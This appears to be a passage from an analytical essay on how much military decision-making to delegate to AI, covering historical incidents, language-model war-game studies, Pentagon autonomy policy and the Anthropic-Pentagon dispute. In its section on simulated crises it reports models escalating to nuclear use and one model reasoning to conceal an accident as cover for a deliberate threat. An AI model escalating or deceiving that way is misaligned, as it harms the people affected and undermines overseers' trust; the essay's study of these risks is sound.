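The Go example shows that a machine can be right when the experts think it is wrong. But AlphaGo could practice under the real rules of Go, while a simulated war, like the simulated hotel guests, may not behave like the real thing. Vicksburg is a less useful comparison. Sherman knew Grant and understood his plan, and still thought it reckless. People also remember the campaign because it worked, while many reckless-looking plans have failed for the reasons everyone predicted.

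Sherman also obeyed because Grant outranked him, and an AI has no rank. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models business strategy and finds that an AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is superior. But Gans assumes that an AI struggles for credibility in decisions that depend heavily on judgment. A baffling war plan probably involves such decisions, so a human general would have to back it with their own authority.

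Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. Agreement would be a reason to trust a plan, and a human would step in when the systems disagreed. The idea comes from artillery, where soldiers calculate a firing solution separately and compare results before anyone shoots. This catches errors in the calculation, but if an observer has sent in the wrong coordinates, the soldiers will all get the same wrong answer. Likewise, AI systems that all lack the fact about Friday's procession may agree that it is a convoy. Disagreement is probably the more useful signal, because it shows that at least one system is wrong.

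Officers could also ask an AI to list the facts its plan depends on, such as a river being shallow enough to cross. It can do this even if it can't convey why it prefers the plan, and someone can then check those facts in person.

A more extreme argument is that nobody will have time to check. An article in Small Wars Journal imagines a war between two armies with artificial general intelligence, in which whichever side slows down to let people intervene is shattered. That may well be true of shooting down missiles, but it is much less convincing for deciding whether to start a campaign, which can take months to carry out. An army also gains nothing by acting faster on a wrong decision, such as attacking the funeral procession.

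### Which objections has AI outgrown?

Lindsay also checks war against eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, from a 2017 article by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell. War fails most of them. But the list describes the systems of its time, and current models no longer need every condition:

| Condition | Does it still matter for current models? |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Much less, since a model can work from mixed reports in plain language |
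| Large sets of past examples | Less, though general reading does not supply unrecorded local facts |
| Clear goals and feedback | Yes |
| No long reasoning that depends on common sense | Much less, though models still overlook things they know |
| No need to explain the decision | Partly, since a model can give reasons, but they may not be the real ones |
| Some tolerance for error | Yes |
| A situation that changes slowly | Less, if someone tells the model about the changes |
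| No need for physical skill | Yes, unless the task is office work or the model controls a capable robot |

The conditions that have weakened most concern the kind of material a machine can handle. They mattered a great deal for a program that could only sort images or estimate a number. Lindsay classes all current AI, including text generators, as automated prediction, and regards artificial general intelligence as science fiction. Language models do learn by predicting text, but that text can be a battle plan, a list of the plan's weaknesses or an estimate of how an ally will react, so classing them as prediction does not rule out many tasks.

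Clear goals are harder to supply because governments, generals and allies disagree about what a war is for and what sacrifices it justifies. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, a system reports with 98.7% confidence that a swarm of attack drones is in NATO airspace over the Baltics, and recommends lethal fire. The officer on duty, Rostova, fears that shooting could start a wider war, so she asks a ground unit to check by eye.

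The bank's rule for card payments applies here too. If she thinks firing at something harmless would be 200 times as bad as missing a real attack, the rule gives a threshold of 200/201, or about 99.5%, so 98.7% is not enough. An officer from a country under the drones' flight path might accept the same prediction but put the ratio at 20. His threshold would be about 95%, so he would fire at once.

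With better AI, such officers would disagree less often, because a more accurate detector would leave fewer cases between the two thresholds. AI could also help each officer predict what the other's government would accept. But neither officer can be certain, and an enemy who wants to divide the alliance has good reason to send drones that are hard to identify.

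## What do military incidents and war games show?

The funeral procession and the drone swarm are invented scenarios, so they can show how a missing fact could lead to a disaster, but not whether one ever has. Real incidents are better evidence, and four questions make them easier to compare: which fact mattered, who knew it, whether anyone could have given it to the machine, and whether having it would have changed the outcome.

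### Petrov and the five missiles

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command center for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. It was a tense time because three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner. Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. The protocols required Petrov to report an attack to his commanders, but he judged the warning to be a false alarm.

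Petrov was right. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and he remembered thinking that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also knew Oko was new and did not fully trust it. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, though it could not have detected real missiles until minutes later.

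In WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis describes the decision as a feeling in Petrov's gut. That makes it sound like tacit knowledge, but Petrov could state his reasons in a couple of sentences. A rough calculation shows how strong the first one was. Suppose he initially thought that a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely. Suppose also that one real attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles, while half of all false alarms would look like that. Then

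chance of a real attack = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2%

Even if he had started 90% sure the attack was real, the answer would be only about 15%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how unlikely a small attack was.

Programmers could have given Oko this knowledge, for example with a rule that lowered its confidence when it detected only a few missiles. The Soviet military was already teaching its officers the same idea. But the rule would have been dangerous if the Americans had learned of it, because they could have begun an attack with five missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. A current language model would probably raise the same doubt as Petrov without a rule, although his story is so famous that a correct answer would prove little.

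It is less clear what would have happened without Petrov. The National Park Service notes that he gets credit for preventing a mistaken nuclear retaliation, but he did not control the missiles, and his commanders might have waited for the radar. Petrov told the BBC years later that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, and he thought any of them would have raised the alarm. If he was right, having a person in the room was not enough, because a colleague who had presumably heard the same lectures about massive attacks might have known the relevant fact and not used it.

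### The Patriots in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three people. Its operators did not overrule it in time. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also mentions a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the Patriot's radar.

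The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated. In this war, the Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

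The most important piece of context was how few enemy missiles there were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, those missions would produce about four false reports. An operator who fired at every report would be right more than 99% of the time in a war with 1,000 enemy missiles, but with only nine, about 30% of the targets would be friendly.

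Commanders knew what kind of war they were fighting, but the Patriot was designed for a different one. Its operating protocol was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach the Board considered appropriate for heavy missile attacks. In the Tornado's case, the operators had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

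Britain's Ministry of Defence held its own inquiry into the Tornado and found that the criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and should have been much narrower given what Iraq was likely to have. This is a good example of an unknown known, because intelligence officers knew which weapons Iraq was likely to have and engineers could have put that information into the software. The inquiry also concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

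Other failures had less to do with missing context. Military aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by automatically answering a coded radio signal. The Defense Science Board found that this system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix a known problem. The Board also found that Patriots, radar planes and warships were much worse at sharing information than people tended to assume. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone" while another unit had a better picture of the same sky, even though the armed forces had had many years to build the connection between them.

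The Board proposed giving operators more oversight and control, along with better software, displays and training. More control alone might not have saved the Tornado, because an operator who sees only a symbol marked as a missile has no more information than the software and may be slower. The automatic protocol had also done its main job, stopping ballistic missiles, well. The Patriots definitely stopped eight of the nine and probably stopped the ninth, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The operators needed to know which aircraft were coming home, and by what route, before one appeared on the screen.

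### When the instruments were right

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking with weapons control. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later, the captain fired two missiles at what he believed was an F-14 fighter diving toward his ship.

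Aegis recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that crew members had reported it as descending and sending a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport. The investigators concluded that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role in the incident.

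Aegis had data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but it did not display this crucial fact clearly, and the people making the decision did not know it. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and compare readings over time to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A simple program could have compared the readings and put the word "climbing" beside the aircraft on the main screen. That would probably have helped, although a crew convinced that it was under attack might have ignored it.

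The crew also had background knowledge, and it made matters worse. They had intelligence warnings that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and might attack over the July 4 weekend. These warnings made an unidentified aircraft from that airport look like a fighter. The crew also had a timetable of commercial flights, but someone who checked it during the battle missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. Like Petrov, the crew of the Vincennes read their instruments in light of what their superiors had told them to expect.

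The Vincennes incident supports a case for more automation, at least in presenting information. A system can compare an aircraft's altitude with earlier readings without being affected by fear. But Aegis had no record of what the airliner's pilots intended and could not have determined on its own whether the aircraft was hostile. A crew member suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but the captain had perhaps three minutes to weigh this against several reports that turned out to be wrong.

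### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot repeat these incidents with a different machine, so they put language models into invented crises. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that recent nuclear war games have produced alarming headlines.

In the war games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

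At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one, because it became far more willing to escalate.

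In Payne's game, the program also occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player learned that it was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. The player sometimes had a reason not to reveal the accident. In one game, Claude reasoned that its rival might take an accident for part of a calculated strategy, which would provide cover for Claude's next deliberate threat. Both times that GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. An honest explanation might not have helped, since a rival would have good reason to doubt it.

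The models also overlooked information they had. Shortly before one deadline, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffing might hide preparations for a real strike, then predicted that it would only make another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude suggested that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would go. The deadline was part of the scenario, so the models had the key fact, but they gave more weight to their opponent's past behavior.

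The games had no human players, so they cannot show that people would have been more careful. They also had a winner and a loser, so a player might lose by giving up some territory, even when the same concession might save a real country. The refusal to make concessions could therefore come partly from the rules.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models chose from a short list of actions in each scenario. The country and some of the wording varied, and the models answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers either threatened or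 used them. Each scenario required only one decision, with no opponent fighting back and nothing to win.

When asked the same escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Even a fairly consistent model can produce a figure this low. If it gives its most common answer 85% of the time, all five answers will match about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). But for 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not discover.

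The models did add context that the scenarios left out. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers on behalf of China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may reflect real military doctrine, while others may come from the models' training. The researchers had no expert answers for comparison, so they could not say which differences were mistakes.

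### Comparisons with people

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts, though the models they tested are now old. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams in the same situation, playing 80 games per set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

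The researchers also tested the effect of leaving out the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. When the briefing included these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire until someone fired at them. It is hard to say whether stating the priorities improved the decisions, because firing first may protect a crew and also start a war. All the human teams had the priorities, so there is no way to tell how much the experts would have guessed without them.

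Extra information sometimes had no effect. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that a team's members were all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with each other.

Other evidence suggests that the right instruction can matter more than added knowledge. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports simulations in which a small Mistral model played all eight countries in a 14-day crisis, ten times under each condition. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation, including how adversaries misread each other, lowered the average escalation score by 8%. Asking the model to think through ways to de-escalate before acting lowered it by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. The model may already have had the relevant knowledge but not used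 it until prompted. But the instruction also came close to giving the model the desired answer, and the score did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but compared them with students instead of experts. Groups of students had represented countries or organizations in four crisis exercises, choosing economic, security and political actions. Six models received the same background reading and options. In the first round, they matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%. With three to six options per choice, random guessing would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time, so the models' second-round agreement was hardly better than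 chance.

The students had discussed the first round's results before making their second-round choices. If the models had no record of those discussions, they lacked some of the context behind the students' decisions. But the second round included only 45 choices, and other groups of students might have differed from these as often as the models did. The students were also beginners who had seen a short presentation, so a model that differed from them may have made the better choice.

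### What the Russia experts noticed

The clearest example of knowledge missing from a prompt comes from a war game held in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform under military escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard in the Arctic. The game's five turns covered about a day. The prompt set out Russia's priorities, how much influence its institutions had, and a penalty for escalation.

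ChatGPT played well enough to divide the alliance. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT's response included armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged video that made the boarding look like aggression. Some NATO players wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognized this mixture of pressure and deniability as realistic.

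But the Russia experts thought ChatGPT acted too sensibly. It never made a direct nuclear threat, staged a shocking display of force or used personal contacts between leaders to apply pressure. They said Russian leaders often care more about avoiding humiliation than about material costs, and take risks because they expect the West to back down. None of this was in the prompt, which included the fact that Vladimir Putin's government had the most influence, but not how Putin tends to behave in a crisis.

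These are mostly facts that people can state, since the experts stated them afterward. A paragraph in the prompt might have changed the machine's play, but the Institute has not tested that yet. Another explanation is that the penalty for escalation discouraged ChatGPT from making nuclear threats, although its training text presumably included plenty about Russian ones. In that case, the problem was less that its designers left out an essential fact than that they gave an instruction that conflicted with it. Wolfe considers both explanations. The standard of realism is also uncertain, because it rests on the judgment of outsiders and no Russian official took part.

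This game revealed a gap because the people who judged the results had knowledge from outside it. Most simulations cannot reveal such a gap, because the designers have to write down the situation, the rules and the options, so local facts that nobody thinks to mention are usually missing for everyone. Even the secret accidents in Payne's games were ones he had thought of. Fixed lists of options can also hide useful answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some arms control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

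A better test would have a group of officers manage a simulated crisis for several days, talking in corridors and on the phone as they normally do. A new officer and a language model would then each take over using only the written records, and researchers would compare their decisions with the original group's. If both made the same mistakes, the problem would be the records, but if only the model made them, the problem would more likely be the model.

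### A disputed targeting system

Far less public evidence exists about what AI does in real targeting. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) mentions the use of language models in the 2026 war on Iran. In *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which gives American commanders in the Middle East detailed information on potential targets. Klare finds it hard to imagine that they did not use it to choose targets among Iran's leaders, but this is an inference. Neither account traces a mistaken strike to an AI system.

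In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to the officers, Lavender used machine learning to rate how closely people in Gaza resembled known militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said that the military had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and approved the lists for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

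The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts agree that the database existed and was used in intelligence work. The allegations about how it rated people, how often it was wrong and how carefully anyone checked its ratings come from anonymous officers, though six people with direct experience are a serious source.

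One alleged kind of error fits the idea of an unknown known well. The officers said the system sometimes flagged people for using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The new owner and his family would know the phone had changed hands. The military could not easily have asked them, but an analyst might have noticed that the voice or the daily routine had changed, although twenty seconds is unlikely to be enough for that. The officers also said the system confused militants with police and civil defense workers, whose communication patterns looked similar.

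Even if all of this is true, missing facts would explain only part of the harm. Officers alleged that the military had accepted the error rate and, early in the war, allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Those were decisions about how many civilian deaths to accept, and a perfect list of militants would not have changed them.

### Which cases fit?

| Case | The fact, and who had it | Could the machine have had it? | Would it have changed the outcome? | Main explanation |
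|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | A real attack would be massive; Soviet officers | Yes, as a rule | Petrov used it, but what his commanders would have done is unknown | Sensor error, corrected by unstated context |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Few enemy missiles, many friendly aircraft; commanders | Yes, through narrower criteria and better links | Probably | Partly an unknown known, but also bad doctrine and faulty identification |
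| Vincennes, 1988 | The aircraft was climbing; Aegis | It did | Probably, if the crew had noticed | Haste, expectation and poor displays |
| Arctic war game, 2025 | How Russian leaders take risks; the Russia experts | Yes, in the prompt | Possibly, but untested | Unknown known, or a penalty that rewarded caution |
| Lavender, as alleged | A phone had changed hands; its users | Only with more investigation | Possibly for that person | Partly an unknown known, but also haste and policy |

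Of the real incidents, the Tornado case best supports the unknown-knowns explanation, though it explains only some of what went wrong. The second Patriot shootdown is harder to classify because the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The outcome did not clearly depend on knowledge that people could not put into words in any of these cases. People had usually failed to pass the knowledge on, or had built a system with no place for it.

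Petrov's success is also weak evidence of how often background knowledge leads people to the right answer. On December 7, 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching and reported it. The radar could not show that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from California that morning, but the officer who took the call, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, knew this. He told the operators not to worry. The bombers were on their way, but the aircraft on the radar were Japanese planes heading for Pearl Harbor.

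## What should militaries delegate, and on what terms?

Armies have long given orders that leave most things unsaid. The US Army calls this approach mission command, which "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution", according to doctrine quoted in *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026). The commander states an operation's purpose and intended result, known as the commander's intent, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, where detailed orders were often out of date by the time they arrived. Mission command works because subordinates have had the same training, know the same doctrine and often know the commander personally.

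### One order, worked through

Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant, "Hold the bridge until dawn so that the brigade can cross." Knowing the purpose helps her decide what to do if the situation changes. If enemy tanks approach, blowing up the bridge would stop them, but then the brigade couldn't cross either. If she hears on the radio that the brigade will use a ford downstream instead, she'll realize the bridge matters much less and ask where she is needed.

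A current language model would very likely draw both conclusions from the same words. But it might also focus on stopping the tanks and overlook what the bridge is for, much as models overlooked the car when users asked about the car wash.

Knowing the purpose doesn't give the lieutenant other relevant facts. An ambulance crosses the bridge most nights without lights because its driver is afraid of drones. The platoon that held the bridge last week knows this, and the captain assumes the platoon told the lieutenant. In an unrecorded conversation, another officer promised the mayor that farmers could bring their animals across at five in the morning. The lieutenant's sergeant can often tell a frightened driver from a dangerous one, though he can't fully explain how.

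If an AI system guarded the bridge, someone would have to enter the information about the ambulance and the promise to the mayor. Nobody could enter the sergeant's knowledge of drivers this way, though the system might learn some of it from video of many checkpoints if the records also show which drivers turned out to be dangerous. Even then, drivers in this valley may behave differently from those in the videos.

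Rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, fill part of the gap. They can specify areas and weapons, list buildings that nobody may strike, and name the officers who must approve an attack. At the bridge, they might require soldiers to fire a flare when a vehicle crosses a painted line, then a shot into the road, and allow them to fire at the vehicle if it keeps coming. A machine could follow these steps, probably more consistently than a tired soldier.

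But such rules usually allow soldiers to defend themselves against "hostile intent", and someone has to decide whether a speeding van shows it. The law of war also forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no agreed rate for comparing the two, and the advantage of stopping one van depends on how much of the brigade is already across. The captain could set a fixed threshold beforehand, such as 99% confidence that the van is hostile, but the right threshold may change between midnight and dawn.

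### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. It bans neither, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

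Several other requirements relate to missing knowledge. Testing must be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. A weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also review a weapon again if changes to its software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it beyond what they approved.

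The rule about breaking off or asking is sensible, but a weapon can follow it only if it detects a problem. The ambulance is inside the area at the right time of night and behaves like an enemy vehicle, so a program that has no information about the ambulance would not detect a problem.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable, since shooting down a missile over the sea needs less deliberation than attacking a van near a village. But it also means that two programs can comply while giving people very different roles. The primer also explains that human judgment does not require manual control. A person can decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, then leave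 it to find its own targets. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is true only if the loop includes somebody who switched the weapon on earlier, and specialists do not normally use the term that way.

Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people. A system like the Patriot would probably qualify, although it would still need ordinary testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need, and Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

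The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This seems right where people approve recommendations too quickly to assess them, because the software is then effectively choosing the targets.

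President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review of the policy every year. No new version seems to have become public by early December, three months after the September 3 deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest that outsiders can read. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a quick revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security, a legal forum, was more hopeful and called the update a chance to tighten the definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

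The Pentagon is hurrying to build the forces that these rules would govern. It plans to have a new command for drones and robots in initial operation by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Written rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of these projects didn't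 know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system, its owners may never learn that it mistakes ambulances for targets.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

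In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon later reportedly asked the companies to allow their AI to be used for "all lawful purposes". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also said the two uses had never been part of the company's contracts.

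On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage or infiltration.

The Pentagon holds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. In court, the Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. It said the designation was a response to the contract terms Anthropic had refused, not to the company's views on safety. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports these arguments. The defense official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software.

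The two sides are largely addressing different questions, so both could be correct. Anthropic's argument about weapons depends on what its models can do, and may no longer hold if the models improve. The Pentagon's argument is about who has the right to decide, which would matter just as much if the models were perfect. Permission to use a model for all lawful purposes does not make it fit for a weapon, because a lawful use can still go badly wrong. The Pentagon can reply that its own directive requires testing first.

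Anthropic also knows more than commanders do about how Claude fails, but less about the operation they are planning. A fixed contract term cannot account for an operation that nobody has planned yet. But if the company waits and asks how the military is using its model, officers may fear that it will withdraw the model when they need it. According to the Congressional Research Service, such questions from Anthropic reportedly helped start the dispute.

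Courts have reached conflicting decisions, under different laws, on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "illegal and baseless". On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, under a law that the court said does not require a company to have bad motives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included one agency's report that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a statement by Anthropic that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling "completely validates the Department's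 position", and Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still undecided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case. Neither ruling settles whether a language model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put a language model in such a weapon.

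### Why a person in the process may not help

Both sides accept that people should be responsible for the use of force. But a responsible person does not necessarily know what the machine is missing. She may have no time to think about it, like the Patriot operators, who had 60 seconds. She may have so many decisions to review that it makes sense to leave some to the machine, as in the economists' model of attention. She may also be too far away. An officer at a headquarters 500 kilometers from the bridge sees the dark van on the same video that the program processes and, like the program, has no information about the ambulance.

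Even people who have formed their own view often give it up when a machine disagrees. In two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, volunteers acted as drone operators. They saw a rapid series of pictures of possible targets, each marked as friend or enemy, then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

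The volunteers weren't soldiers, and they saw each picture so briefly that it was reasonable for them to doubt their memory. Someone who knows about the ambulance has a much better reason to stick to their judgment. But real operators also have to judge unclear images, and they usually have good grounds to think the machine is better than random, which makes it harder to contradict.

Training may help, although a little could be worse than none. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a one-day introduction to AI could make them too trusting.

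Improving a machine can let more mistakes through, because people watch it less closely. Pfaff (2026) makes this point in *From Reliability to Fit*, drawing on John Zerilli and colleagues. Suppose a program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and an alert reviewer catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. An improved program makes only 20 mistakes, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only 30%, so 14 get through. The danger has a limit, because a program that made only 5 mistakes would let fewer through than either, even if nobody checked it.

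For mistakes that come from a missing fact, the reviewer has to know the fact and also act on it. If k is the chance that she knows it, and a is the chance that she then overrules the machine,

chance of catching the mistake = k × a

Suppose k is 0.2 and a is 0.4 for an officer at headquarters, so she catches 8% of such mistakes. Training that doubles a to 0.8 raises this to 16%. If a phone line to soldiers at the bridge instead raised k to 0.9, she would catch 36%. With both changes, she would catch 72%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why training a reviewer to be skeptical achieves little if she cannot find out what the machine is missing.

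### Fitting people and machines together

Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, would assess the officer, the program, the phone line and the soldiers at the bridge as one system. He thinks militaries focus too much on whether a model is reliable. Reliability is a fair test for what he calls puzzles, such as whether an object is a tank, because someone can check the image. It works badly for mysteries, such as what the enemy intends, because nobody can check the answer beforehand and a failed plan may still have been the best one available.

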